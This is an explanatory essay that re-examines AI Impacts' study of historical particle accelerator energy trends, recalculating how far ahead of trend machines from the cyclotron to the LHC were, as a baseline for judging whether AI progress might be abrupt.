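# Particle accelerator energies: whether any machine broke the trend, and what a fast, smooth trend implies for AI takeoff

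## What AI Impacts measured, and how it defined a jump

A particle accelerator uses electric and magnetic fields to bring charged particles, usually protons or electrons, to very high speeds. Physicists then let the particles strike a piece of matter or a second beam and study what comes out. They usually rate an accelerator by its energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt (eV) is the energy one electron gains across one volt, and MeV, GeV and TeV stand for a million, a billion and a trillion electronvolts. The record energy, as physicists usually chart it, rose about tenfold every six years between 1930 and the late 1980s.

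AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined whether accelerator performance grew steadily or in large jumps. *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), written primarily by Rick Korzekwa, reports that no accelerator arrived more than ten years ahead of the previous trend in particle energy, collision energy, or Lorentz factor, which is a particle's total energy divided by its rest energy (the energy it has from its mass alone). The group's website dates the study to 7 February 2020. Its wiki has a nearly identical text under the same title, dated 26 March 2019, but the notes list web pages that Korzekwa consulted on 30 June 2019, so that text must have been finished after March.

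AI Impacts studied accelerators as part of a wider project, the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which Katja Grace, Korzekwa and two colleagues collected cases of abrupt progress to judge whether AI is likely to advance abruptly too. The frequency of jumps in other technologies would give them a baseline, which they could then adjust using evidence about AI itself. They thought the answer mattered in practice because a large jump would arguably bring advanced AI sooner than people predict and shift more power. In that case, they thought, researchers should spend more time on preparation and warning signs and less on extrapolating present trends.

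AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions and favoured technologies that looked likely to contain a jump, so its sample is tilted towards trends with jumps. It found at least one jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but the accelerator trend was smooth.

### The energy measures

Particle energy, the simplest of the three measures, is the kinetic energy the machine gives each particle. It is the wrong measure for a physicist who wants to produce new particles. As Wolfgang Panofsky and Martin Breidenbach of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center explain in *Accelerators and Detectors* (1998), whether a collision can set off a given process depends on its centre-of-mass energy, which is the total energy of the collision in the frame where the momenta cancel. When a moving proton strikes a proton at rest, the debris has to carry the beam's momentum forward, and the energy of that forward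 motion cannot go into making new particles.

The arithmetic is short. In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m obey E² − p² = m², the relation with which Jackson (2000), in *Kinematics*, begins. The same combination for the whole collision, total energy squared minus total momentum squared, gives the square of the centre-of-mass energy. A proton at rest adds energy m and no momentum, so for a beam proton of total energy E:

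E_cm² = (E + m)² − p² = 2m² + 2mE

If two equal beams meet head-on, the momenta cancel from the start and nothing goes to waste:

E_cm = 2E

A machine with a stationary target can use half of the beam's kinetic energy at low speeds, but a much smaller fraction at high speeds. Collision energy then grows only with the square root of beam energy, so getting ten times the collision energy takes a hundred times the beam energy.

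Colliders, in which two beams meet head-on, and fixed-target machines, whose beam strikes matter at rest, therefore do not fit naturally on one chart. Physicists put them there by asking what beam energy a fixed-target machine would need to match a given collider. Turning the first formula round gives this equivalent beam energy:

E_eq = (E_cm² − 2m²) / 2m ≈ E_cm² / 2m

The square means that a tenfold rise in centre-of-mass energy appears on the chart as a hundredfold rise. Three hypothetical proton machines show how far the measures can drift apart, taking the proton's rest energy as 0.938 GeV and counting it in the beam energy:

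| Machine | Particle energy | Centre-of-mass energy | Equivalent beam energy | Lorentz factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 GeV beam on protons at rest | 100 GeV | 13.8 GeV | 100 GeV | 107 |
| Two 100 GeV beams, head-on | 100 GeV | 200 GeV | about 21,300 GeV | 107 |
| Two 1,000 GeV beams, head-on | 1,000 GeV | 2,000 GeV | about 2.1 million GeV | 1,066 |

The top and middle rows use the same beam, but in the middle row it is aimed at another beam. Particle energy and Lorentz factor stay the same, while centre-of-mass energy rises by a factor of about 14 and equivalent beam energy by a factor of more than 200. Whether the first colliders look like a leap therefore depends a good deal on the measure.

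The standard chart uses equivalent beam energy. AI Impacts was unsure why, but noted that this measure, unlike centre-of-mass energy, allows comparison with earlier machines. It converted the chart's values into the other three quantities and reported a finding for each, but reported none for equivalent beam energy itself, where a switch to colliders looks most dramatic.

The highest Lorentz factors mostly come from electron machines, because an electron's rest energy is only 0.511 MeV, about 1/1,836 of a proton's. With 1 GeV of kinetic energy, an electron has a Lorentz factor near 2,000 and a proton has one of about 2. The Lorentz factor is a fair measure of how close a machine brings its particles to the speed of light, but a poor guide to what the machine can discover.

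The study does not make a further adjustment for the internal structure of protons, which are bundles of quarks and gluons. In a violent collision, a single quark or gluon from each proton interacts, carrying only part of that proton's energy. Panofsky and Breidenbach therefore treat the collision energy between these constituents as the relevant one, and they divide the energies of proton colliders by about six to compare them with electron colliders. Dividing by a constant makes no difference within a series of proton colliders, but it can change which machine holds the record when the series also includes electron colliders.

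### The test for a jump

The procedure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the group's practice as of December 2019. A researcher looks at the record up to some date and decides whether it has been growing linearly (the same amount each year) or exponentially (the same percentage each year). The previous rate is then the average yearly progress from the first point of that trend to the last point before the machine under test. Only those two end points enter the calculation, and there is no line of best fit. The researcher works out how many years the new machine's gain would have taken at the previous rate and subtracts the years that really passed. For an exponential trend:

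D = log(E_new / E_prev) / r − (t_new − t_prev)

r = log(E_prev / E_first) / (t_prev − t_first)

Here D is the size of the jump in years, E is the chosen energy measure, and t is the date. For a linear trend, the formula uses plain differences instead of logarithms, as in AI Impacts' own example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

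AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years' progress as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years' as a large discontinuity. Sparse or noisy data can produce jumps this size even when little has happened, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-formed trend. AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust". It did not test points with fewer than two earlier points, because they had no trend to break.

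The subtraction at the end of the formula removes the time spent waiting for a new accelerator, so a large jump in energy after a long wait may not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts gives the extreme case in which nothing happens for a hundred years and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once. The method registers no discontinuity there, because it detects sudden progress only when it is ahead of schedule.

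The improvement needed to count as a jump also depends on how fast the trend was already going. If the record rises tenfold every six years, a machine that starts two years after the last record-holder has to beat it by more than a factor of 100 to be over ten years early. After five years, the factor is over 300. In a technology that improves by 2% a year, a newcomer after two years needs only a 27% improvement. An accelerator could multiply the record by twenty overnight and still not count as a jump. AI Impacts' verdict is therefore compatible with some very large single steps, and the record did not creep smoothly upward.

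At least at high energies, the squaring in the equivalent beam energy does not change how many years a jump is worth. Squaring doubles the logarithm of the gain, but it also doubles the previous rate, and the two cancel. A hundredfold step in a trend that rises tenfold every six years is worth twelve years, and so is a tenfold step in a trend that rises tenfold every twelve. The measures give different results only where the relation between them changes: at low energies, where the square-root law does not yet hold, and, for particle energy, at the switch from fixed targets to colliders.

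AI Impacts left the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement, with some rules of thumb. Researchers leaned towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases and did not search for curves that fit better. When growth seemed to have entered a faster phase, they generally started a new trend at the third point, so it took two jumps in a row to change the expected trend. AI Impacts gave less guidance on slowdowns, such as the one accelerators eventually had. Researchers could revise their best guess at each point, but usually did not.

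The choice of past trend can determine whether a machine counts as a discontinuity. A machine might beat the record tenfold after a ten-year gap. If the record had been growing tenfold every six years, the machine is four years late. But if the researcher decides that growth has slowed to tenfold every 25 years, and measures from the start of the slow phase, the same machine is 15 years early and counts as a discontinuity. For all three accelerator measures, AI Impacts chose a single exponential over the whole history. This keeps the fast early decades in the average, so a machine from the later, slower decades is less likely to count as a discontinuity. That is a defensible reading of the plots, though not the only one.

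### The data and their limits

AI Impacts took all its data from one Livingston chart, a plot of accelerator energy on a logarithmic scale against the year each machine started. These charts are named after the physicist who published the first one. This one was fairly recent, had many points, and came from the slides of an accelerator physics course at Cornell University. The researchers read the points off the chart in two series, one for hadrons (protons and other particles built from quarks) and one for leptons (here, electrons and positrons).

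Misreading a point on a logarithmic plot by a tenth of a power of ten makes the energy wrong by about a quarter, but at tenfold growth every six years, that changes the size of the jump by only 0.6 years. An error in a start date changes it by the same number of years as the error. Neither mistake is likely to hide a jump well above the threshold, though a jump of nine or eleven years could land on either side of it. A machine missing from the chart is a more serious problem, because its successor then appears to make both steps at once, or, if the missing machine itself made the jump, the jump never shows up.

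Korzekwa described the conversion in a separate note, *Computing particle energy and center-of-mass energy from “effective energy” data*. "Effective energy" is his name for equivalent beam energy. For fixed-target machines he took the chart's value as the particle energy. For colliders he applied a Lorentz transform, the rule in special relativity for moving between frames of reference, to get from the imaginary fixed-target collision to the frame in which the momenta cancel. If the imaginary beam proton has Lorentz factor γ, each proton in the real collision has

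γ′ = √((γ + 1) / 2)

which is close to √(γ/2) when γ is large. This is the formula for E_cm above in another form. Korzekwa suspected that many people who draw these charts use the approximate version for every collider.

His note also establishes that the energies exclude rest energy, a point the study leaves open. Korzekwa inferred that the charts plot kinetic energy because they start far below the proton's rest energy, and he computed the collision energy the same way, as 2(γ′ − 1)m, leaving out the rest energy of the two protons. This makes a large difference in the early years. When a proton beam on a stationary target goes from 1 MeV to 10 MeV, the kinetic part of the collision energy rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 MeV, while the full centre-of-mass energy rises by only a quarter of one percent, from about 1,877 to 1,881.5 MeV. Leaving out rest energy therefore makes the trend steep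 from the start, which raises the previous rate that every later machine is compared with.

Electron machines were harder to convert. An electron is so light that when a slow one hits a proton, almost all its kinetic energy is available, so Korzekwa needed no conversion up to roughly 100 MeV. For a handful of machines at higher energies, he solved the equations numerically. Above a Lorentz factor of 4,000, or about 2 GeV, he treated every machine as an electron-positron collider, though he said he was not certain they all were, and used the equal-mass formula again. He does not say which mass he used there. It should be the proton's, because the chart defines equivalent beam energy against a proton at rest. With the electron's mass, the collision energy of each electron collider would be about 43 times too low.

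None of this suggests the verdict is wrong, but it rests on the judgement of a small team working quickly across many technologies, and AI Impacts itself expected "many minor errors" in the collection as a whole. The study's brevity is a more practical limit. It consists of three plots and three one-line verdicts, with the year-by-year figures in a linked spreadsheet. It reports that no jump exceeded ten years, but it names no individual machine and doesn't give the size of the largest jump, so a reader can't tell whether the nearest case was two years early or nine.

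## 1930 to 1970: a new kind of machine each time the old one reached its limit

Milton Stanley Livingston built the first working cyclotron as a graduate student at Berkeley. Some twenty years later, in a 1954 book, he first published the chart that now carries his name, according to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*. Livingston (1959), in the lecture *History of the Cyclotron*, described a later version in which he drew a separate curve for each type of accelerator. The outer edge of all the curves was almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with energy rising tenfold every six years. He gave the same figure in his 1962 textbook with John Blewett, quoted in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009). Livingston plotted beam energy, which was the natural choice when nearly every beam struck a target at rest.

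Later physicists found slightly different slopes, partly because they switched to equivalent beam energy. In 1980 Panofsky, in *Needs versus means in high-energy physics*, put the rise at tenfold every seven years. He describes this as growth in collision energy, but his chart plots colliders at their equivalent beam energy, so the seven-year figure applies to that measure. In the late 1990s Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, gave a factor of about 33 per decade, or tenfold every 6.6 years, also in equivalent beam energy. Their end points, 10⁵ eV in 1930 and 10¹⁵ eV in 1988, imply a steeper rise of about 53 per decade.

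The choice of slope slightly affects the ten-year test. To pass, a machine that starts one year after the last record-holder needs a 68-fold gain on the six-year slope and a 37-fold gain on the seven-year slope.

### High voltage and the cyclotron

In the 1920s, X-ray equipment ran at 100 to 200 kilovolts. At much higher voltages, the insulation failed or charge leaked through the air. Physicists who wanted to break up atomic nuclei relied on particles from radium and thorium, which had several MeV each but were very few. In 1928 George Gamow, and separately Edward Condon and Ronald Gurney, used quantum mechanics to show how charged particles can penetrate a nucleus. Their work suggested that 500 keV or less might be enough for light elements. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton at Cambridge split lithium nuclei with protons of about 400 keV in 1932.

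Their machine sent each particle through the full voltage once, so the voltage its insulation could withstand limited the particle's energy. Better designs raised that limit, but Panofsky and Breidenbach put the maximum for electrostatic machines at about 10 MeV.

Lawrence's cyclotron avoided the problem by using a small voltage many times. A magnetic field bends an ion's path into a circle, which brings it back to the same gap again and again, and an alternating voltage across the gap pushes it each time. The scheme works because the number of laps per second does not depend on the ion's speed:

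f = qB / 2πm

Here q is the ion's charge, m is its mass and B is the field strength. A faster ion travels round a proportionally larger circle, so a voltage alternating at a fixed frequency stays in step with it.

In January 1931, Livingston's first machine, with a magnet four inches across, brought hydrogen ions to 80 keV using only about 1,000 volts. An 11-inch successor produced 1.22 MeV protons on 9 January 1932 (Courant 1997, *Milton Stanley Livingston*). That November, a 27-inch machine reached 4.8 MeV with hydrogen molecules that had lost an electron. The Berkeley group kept enlarging the magnet and by late 1937 had accelerated deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) to 8 MeV. The 60-inch cyclotron of 1939 reached about 20 MeV.

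Relativity set the next limit. The mass in the formula grows as the ion gains energy, so each lap takes longer and the ion arrives late at the gap. According to Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, an ion could make only 70 to 100 turns before it was too far out of step to gain more energy. McMillan (1959), in *History of the Cyclotron*, recalls that Hans Bethe and a colleague pointed out the limit around 1937, when size and budgets still limited cyclotrons. Lawrence planned a cyclotron that would reach 100 MeV within the few turns available, but his group estimated that this would need about 1.4 million volts, which made high voltage a problem again.

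### Phase stability and strong focusing

Vladimir Veksler in the Soviet Union and Edwin McMillan in the United States independently found a way past this limit in 1944 and 1945. If the operator lowers the frequency of the accelerating voltage as the ions take longer to complete each lap, the ions stay in step with it. An ion with slightly too much energy takes longer to complete its lap, arrives late and gets a weaker push, which brings its energy back towards that of the others. This effect, called phase stability, lets a modest voltage act on the same ion tens of thousands of times.

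The Berkeley group tested the idea on an old cyclotron in 1946 and then applied it to Lawrence's big machine, which had a magnet 184 inches across. The magnet had been ready since 1942 and was used to separate uranium isotopes during the war. In November 1946 the new "synchrocyclotron" accelerated deuterons to 190 MeV, nearly twice the original goal, using at most 20,000 volts. In 1949 it accelerated protons to 350 MeV. The University of Chicago's *The long and strange lives of Enrico Fermi’s accelerator building at UChicago* describes the next record-holder, a 450 MeV machine completed in 1951.

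Ions in a synchrocyclotron spiral outwards, so the magnet has to cover the whole disc. In a synchrotron the magnetic field rises as the particles gain energy, which keeps them on a single circle, so the machine needs magnets only around the ring. This greatly reduced the magnet weight needed for a given energy. Chicago's magnet weighed 2,500 tons. The Cosmotron, the proton synchrotron that Livingston started at Brookhaven, weighed 2,000 tons, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physics Today's *Brookhaven Breaks a Record* (1952) put its energy on 10 June 1952 at 2.25 GeV, five times Chicago's, and it reached its full 3.3 GeV in January 1953. Physics Today's *Bevatron Launched* (1954) reported that the larger Bevatron at Berkeley, designed for 6.25 GeV, had reached 5 GeV by 12 March 1954.

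The Bevatron weighed 10,000 tons, and weight was now the obstacle to higher energies. Its particles wandered so far from their ideal path that the opening inside the magnets had to be 12 inches by 48. In the summer of 1952 Livingston suggested turning some of the Cosmotron's C-shaped magnets to face the other way, mainly to make better use of the space inside them. Ernest Courant expected this to make the beam less stable, but when he did the calculation he found that it made the beam more stable. One magnet squeezes the beam sideways while letting it spread vertically, the next does the opposite, and together they focus it in both directions. Livingston, Courant and Hartland Snyder wrote up the idea in less than two weeks.

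Their paper sketched a 30 GeV machine with an opening of less than an inch. Later studies found that this opening was too small, but the magnets could still be far smaller than before. Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer in Greece, had sent the same idea to Berkeley two years earlier, but people there took it for another crackpot letter.

A delegation from CERN, the European laboratory then being set up, visited Brookhaven that summer, and CERN raised the target for its planned machine from 10 GeV to between 25 and 30. CERN's *The Proton Synchrotron is up and running* reports that the machine reached 24 GeV on the night of 24 November 1959, passing the 10 GeV record of the Soviet laboratory at Dubna. Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron followed in 1960 at about 30 GeV, and in 1967 a Soviet synchrotron at Serpukhov reached 76 GeV.

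### How early each machine was

The table applies AI Impacts' formula for a jump to each of these machines. The results are new calculations from the published energies, not AI Impacts' own figures. They use beam energy and calendar years, start from Palmer and Gallardo's 10⁵ eV in 1930, and date the Dubna record to 1957.

| Machine | Energy and year | Last record before it | Previous rate: years per tenfold rise | Result |
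| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley 184-inch | 190 MeV, 1946 | 20 MeV, 1939 | 3.9 | 3.2 years late |
| Cosmotron | 2.25 GeV, 1952 | 450 MeV, 1951 | 5.7 | 3.0 years early |
| Bevatron | 5 GeV, 1954 | 3.3 GeV, 1953 | 5.1 | 0.1 years late |
| CERN Proton Synchrotron | 24 GeV, 1959 | 10 GeV, 1957 | 5.4 | 0.1 years early |
| Serpukhov | 76 GeV, 1967 | 30 GeV, 1960 | 5.5 | 4.8 years late |

The Cosmotron comes closest to a jump, but it would have needed about 37 GeV in 1952 to be more than ten years early. How early it was depends on the data. It would be only 1.3 years early if a chart left out Chicago and used Berkeley's 350 MeV protons of 1949 as the previous record, and about four years early if the trend began with the 1.22 MeV cyclotron of 1932. Leaving out Dubna moves the Proton Synchrotron from on time to about a year and a half late. None of these choices brings any machine near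 the ten-year threshold.

The early 1930s are harder to judge. Energies rose 48-fold, from 100 keV in 1930 to 4.8 MeV in 1932, which would have taken ten years at the later six-year rate. That would make the 27-inch cyclotron about eight years early, the largest figure of the whole period, although the 4.8 MeV was shared between the two protons of a molecule. But nobody in 1932 had a six-year trend to compare it with. A chart that begins in 1930 also can't show whether accelerators as a group broke with the slower rise of X-ray voltages before them, though they may well have.

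For the later machines, part of the explanation is that the first machine built on a new principle usually reached an energy close to the existing record, and physicists then scaled the design up. The first cyclotron, at 80 keV, was weaker than existing X-ray equipment. The synchrocyclotron used a magnet that Lawrence had ordered for an ordinary cyclotron. Its ninefold gain in energy over the 60-inch machine is less dramatic given the seven years, most of them wartime, between the two.

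Long construction times reduced the jump in record energy that strong focusing produced. The 1952 paper described a machine with about ten times the Cosmotron's energy, but CERN and Brookhaven took seven or eight years to build theirs. In the meantime, the Bevatron and Dubna raised the record with the older, heavier design, so the Proton Synchrotron reached only 2.4 times the energy of its predecessor.

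If Brookhaven had switched on a 30 GeV machine in 1952, just after the 2.25 GeV Cosmotron, it would have been less than six years ahead of the trend, because the trend was already so steep. The long wait for such a machine made the energy curve smoother than the progress of the ideas behind it, but there would have been no ten-year jump even without the wait.

Budgets also limited the increases in energy. Courant writes that Brookhaven and Berkeley had both wanted 10 GeV synchrotrons, but the US Atomic Energy Commission could afford only one. The two laboratories settled for smaller machines so that each could have one.

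By the end of the 1960s, beam energy was falling behind Livingston's trend. At his rate, the record would have risen from 30 GeV in 1960 to about 1,400 GeV in 1970, but it reached only 76 GeV. The trend continues past this point in later charts only because they count colliders at their equivalent beam energy.

### How much was money

Palmer and Gallardo divide the growth in accelerator energy roughly equally, in orders of magnitude, between higher spending and new ideas. Equivalent beam energy would rise by a factor of 10¹² from the rectifier generator of 1930 to the Large Hadron Collider, which they expected in 2005. The cost of the leading machine would rise from a few thousand dollars to a few billion, a factor of 10⁶, and they attribute the remaining factor of 10⁶ to new ideas. Over those 75 years, either factor alone would have raised energy tenfold about every twelve and a half years.

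This split between spending and ideas depends heavily on how energy is measured. The Large Hadron Collider's design energy is 7 TeV per proton, so particle energy rises by a factor of only about 7 × 10⁷ over the same period. Dividing by the factor of 10⁶ for spending leaves a factor of about 70 for ideas. Most of the half credited to ideas therefore comes from head-on collisions, which raise equivalent beam energy but not particle energy. If the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation, it also accounts for some of the rise in spending.

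Other estimates of the fall in costs disagree with each other. Panofsky and Breidenbach say that new technologies cut the cost per unit of beam energy by a factor of about 10⁴. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, gives a factor of 10⁶ over fifty years in which energy rose by a factor of 10⁷. Tigner's numbers imply that a leading machine in 1980 cost only about ten times as much as one in 1930, which is hard to believe because the Bevatron had already cost $9 million in 1954.

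Some of the confusion comes from the choice of starting machine. A machine that reached 100 keV for a few thousand dollars cost tens of thousands of dollars per MeV. Lawrence's grant for the 1.22 MeV cyclotron was about $1,000, or some $800 per MeV, though that excludes salaries and anything the laboratory already had. The Bevatron cost about $1,400 per MeV at its design energy. By these rough figures, the cyclotron immediately made each MeV much cheaper, and over the next two decades spending rose at least as fast as energy.

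But new ideas still mattered after 1932. The division assumes that, without them, energy would have kept growing in proportion to spending. However, no amount of money would have gotten an electrostatic generator to 6 GeV, and relativity limited ordinary cyclotrons to energies well below that. Physicists needed new principles to keep reaching higher energies by spending more, so multiplying the two factors probably understates the contribution of ideas.

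### The antiproton

The Bevatron was an ordinary step on the chart, with less than twice the Cosmotron's energy, and yet it could do something the Cosmotron could not. When a proton strikes another proton, the collision can create an antiproton only together with an extra proton. Both original protons survive, so there are four particles of mass m at the end, and the centre-of-mass energy has to be at least 4m. For a target at rest:

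(4m)² = 2m² + 2mE, so E = 7m

Of that 7m, one m is the beam proton's rest energy, and the accelerator must supply the other 6m, about 5.6 GeV, as kinetic energy. Creating a proton and an antiproton takes 1.88 GeV. The Cosmotron, at 3.3 GeV, had 1.24 GeV available for new particles, and the Bevatron, at 6.25 GeV, had 2.03 GeV. Owen Chamberlain, Emilio Segrè and their colleagues found the antiproton at the Bevatron in 1955.

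The energy threshold for making antiprotons is a little less sharp in practice, because protons inside a heavier nucleus are already moving, some of them toward the beam. The Cosmotron's energy was still well below the threshold. Beam energy then rose in line with the trend, and physicists could make antiprotons for the first time.

A lab could also reach the necessary energy before it got results. In January 1932 Berkeley had protons with about three times the energy that Cockcroft and Walton used at Cambridge, but it lacked suitable detectors, and Cambridge split the nucleus first. Livingston recalls that his group was still improving its beam when the news came. Lawrence sent for help building counters, and Berkeley published its confirmation that October.

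## 1971 to 2026: colliding beams, the largest jump and the slowdown

In 1970 the most energetic beam in the world was the 76 GeV proton beam at Serpukhov, but its collisions with protons at rest had a centre-of-mass energy of only about 12 GeV. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, by then more than ten years old, had a beam of 28 GeV. CERN could reach a centre-of-mass energy of 56 GeV by filling two rings with the synchrotron's protons and crossing the beams.

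Physicists had known about this gain since the 1950s. The difficulty was getting enough collisions, because a beam is far thinner than a block of metal and most of the particles in two crossing beams miss each other. Shiltsev (2012), in *High Energy Particle Colliders*, gives the standard measure, called luminosity. If bunches of N₁ and N₂ particles meet f times a second over an area A, then

L = f N₁ N₂ / A

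and the number of events per second is L times the probability factor for the process in question. A collider therefore needs very dense beams that keep circulating for a long time. Laboratories in Italy, the Soviet Union and the United States built small electron colliders in the early 1960s, with collision energies of 1 GeV or less. According to CERN's *First proton collisions*, the laboratory approved a proton version, the Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR), in 1965 and announced its first collisions on 27 January 1971.

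### How early was the ISR?

Physics Today's *ISR collisions at CERN; experiments start this summer* (1971) reported that two 28 GeV beams would match a 1,700 GeV beam on a stationary target. That is 22 times Serpukhov's energy, only four years later. From 10⁵ eV in 1930 to 76 GeV in 1967, the record had grown by 0.159 powers of ten a year. As before, the results are new calculations with AI Impacts' formula:

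D = log₁₀(1,700 / 76) / 0.159 − (1971 − 1967) = 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 years

This puts the ISR further ahead of the trend than any other machine since the early 1930s, but less than halfway to the ten-year threshold. Its first collisions used 15 GeV protons, equivalent to a beam of about 480 GeV, which was only one year early. The ISR eventually reached a collision energy of 63 GeV, and dating that energy to 1971 would make the machine about five years early.

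The jump would have been bigger if CERN had used higher-energy beams. Two 76 GeV beams in 1971 would have matched a fixed-target beam of about 12,300 GeV and come 9.9 years early, almost exactly at the threshold. But the ISR reused an existing synchrotron with little more than a third of Serpukhov's energy, so it doesn't appear in a series of record particle energies. It didn't set a record for Lorentz factor either, because a 28 GeV proton has a Lorentz factor of about 30, which electron machines had long passed.

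For centre-of-mass energy, how early the ISR was depends on how the protons' rest energy is treated and on where the trend begins. The table shows how many years early it was, first for a trend starting in 1930 and then for one starting from the Cosmotron's full energy in 1953.

| Measure | Trend from 1930 | Trend from 1953 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent beam energy | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Centre-of-mass energy, rest energy subtracted | 1 | 7 |
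| Centre-of-mass energy, rest energy included | 27 | 12 |

If the record includes the rest energy of the two protons, it rose only from 1.88 GeV in 1930, nearly all of it rest energy, to 12 GeV in 1967, a factor of 6.4 in 37 years. The ISR then multiplied it by 4.7 in four years, which looks like a huge leap. Without rest energy, the record started at 50 keV and rose about 200,000-fold by 1967. At that rate, the ISR's fivefold gain equals about five years of growth, and it came four years after the previous record.

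Korzekwa subtracted the rest energy, and the ISR was about a year early on that measure. Subtracting it makes physical sense because, when both protons survive a collision, the energy left is exactly the energy available for making new particles. However, most of the steep growth came before accelerators could make new particles. The lightest particle that physicists produce in this way, the pion, has a rest energy of about 135 MeV, and proton beams could not supply that much until the late 1940s. The early part of the curve reflects progress in nuclear physics, where the aim was to get a particle into a nucleus.

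With rest energy included, a single exponential from 1930 fits badly, because the record was almost flat until after the war and then rose quickly. AI Impacts' methodology discusses a similar trend, flat from 1900 to 1967 and then steep, and suggests measuring later progress from the bend. Starting from the bend here, around 1953, makes the ISR 12 years early instead of 27. AI Impacts' rules might also allow a straight line, since the full collision energy rose by a fairly steady 0.6 GeV a year between 1953 and 1967, and that would make the ISR about 65 years early. But AI Impacts leaned towards exponentials in ambiguous cases, so 12 years seems the fairest figure.

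This weakens one of the study's three findings. AI Impacts reports no jump of more than ten years in centre-of-mass energy, which is correct if only the kinetic part is counted and a single exponential is fitted from the beginning. But the ISR probably is a discontinuity in centre-of-mass energy as physicists normally define it. The discontinuity is small, and a researcher might reasonably decline to call it robust, because it passes the ten-year threshold by two years on a trend with few points. No version of the calculation gives the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

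### The colliders that followed

An antiproton has the opposite charge to a proton, so the same magnets can steer both around one ring in opposite directions. CERN used this to turn an existing synchrotron into a collider, which reached 540 GeV in 1981. Fermilab, near Chicago, did the same with the Tevatron, which reached 1.8 TeV. The Tevatron was the first synchrotron with superconducting magnets.

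CERN's machine and the Tevatron were both close to trend in equivalent beam energy. CERN's machine was equivalent to a beam of about 155,000 GeV, a 91-fold gain over the ISR, but it came ten years later, so it was only a year ahead of trend. The Tevatron added another factor of 11. Shiltsev and Zimmermann, in *Accelerator Physics of Colliders*, date its conversion to a collider to 1985, which would make it about two years early. Palmer and Gallardo plot it at 1988, which would make it about one year late.

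The 1981 collider also helps to decide which trend to use for full centre-of-mass energy. It would be 17 years early on a single exponential from 1930, making it a second large surprise straight after the ISR, but it is only four years early on a trend from 1953. The simplest explanation is that the longer trend predicted later machines poorly.

The next American machine, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, might have been a bigger step. It was to collide protons at 40 TeV, equivalent to a beam of 8.5 × 10¹⁷ eV, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. Palmer and Gallardo write that, if the United States had built it on schedule, it would have been "a decade too early" by the historical trend.

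AI Impacts' rule gives a smaller figure. The Super Collider's equivalent beam energy would have been nearly 500 times the Tevatron's, a gain equal to 15 years of progress at the rate up to 1988. If it had opened in 1999, 11 of those years would have passed and it would have been about four years early. To be more than ten years early, it would have had to open by early 1993, the year Congress cancelled it.

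The two answers differ because Palmer and Gallardo compare the Super Collider with a line through the whole history, while AI Impacts counts from the last record. The Tevatron was already about five years ahead of a line with Palmer and Gallardo's slope that passes through their expected date for the next big collider. Their method counts that lead again as part of the Super Collider's. Their slope is also shallower, so the same gain in energy equals more years of progress.

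### The trend after 1988

Palmer and Gallardo expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN to reach an equivalent beam energy of 10¹⁷ eV by 2005 and so "almost exactly continue this trend". That energy corresponds to the LHC's design collision energy of 14 TeV. The LHC began physics runs at 7 TeV in 2010 and reached 13.6 TeV in 2022, close to the forecast energy but 17 years late.

| Machine | Collision energy and year | Equivalent beam energy | Result |
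| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN proton-antiproton collider | 0.54 TeV, 1981 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ eV | 1 year early |
| Tevatron | 1.8 TeV, 1988 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ eV | 1 year late |
| LHC | 7 TeV, 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ eV | 15 years late |
| LHC | 13.6 TeV, 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ eV | 8 years late |

At the rate that held up to 1988, the rise from 1.8 to 13.6 TeV would have taken ten years instead of 34. Even if the LHC had opened at full energy in 2005, it would have been about seven years behind the trend by AI Impacts' method. The forecast looked right only because the Tevatron had been ahead of Palmer and Gallardo's line. If the old rate had continued from 1988 to 2026, the leading collider would now run at about 4,000 TeV, about 300 times the energy of the LHC.

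Shiltsev wrote in 2012 that progress in collision energy had "drastically slowed down" since the early 1990s. Before then, collision energy had grown tenfold per decade. Russia's own large project, a 6 TeV proton machine at Protvino, ended in 1991, two years before the Super Collider did.

A test for upward jumps can't detect any of this. The formula produces a result only when someone sets a new record, so a late machine gets a negative number and a long stall gets none. It had nothing to measure for over two decades between the Tevatron and the LHC. The test would also have shown no discontinuity if energies had kept growing tenfold every six years, although the delay after 1988 departs from the equivalent-energy trend by much more than the ISR did.

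### Why it slowed

In a circular machine, the energy of a fast particle depends on how strongly the magnets can bend its path and on how wide the circle is. For a proton,

E (GeV) = 0.3 × B (tesla) × ρ (metres)

where B is the magnetic field and ρ the bending radius. The LHC has 8.3 tesla magnets and a bending radius of 2,800 metres, which gives 7,000 GeV per beam. Iron magnets stop at about 2 tesla. The Tevatron's superconducting magnets reached 4.4, and the LHC's magnets use the same niobium-titanium alloy at a lower temperature. Its design energy per beam is about seven times the Tevatron's highest. The stronger field accounts for a factor of just under two, and the larger ring for nearly four.

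CERN could afford a ring that size partly because it already had the tunnel, 27 km round, from an electron collider called LEP. The next increase needs either a new tunnel or much stronger magnets. Shiltsev (2017), in *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC*, fitted a rough formula to the costs of 17 large accelerators, some built and some planned. For a machine with superconducting magnets, in billions of 2014 dollars, it is

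cost ≈ 2√(length / 10 km) + 2√(energy / 1 TeV) + 2√(power / 100 MW)

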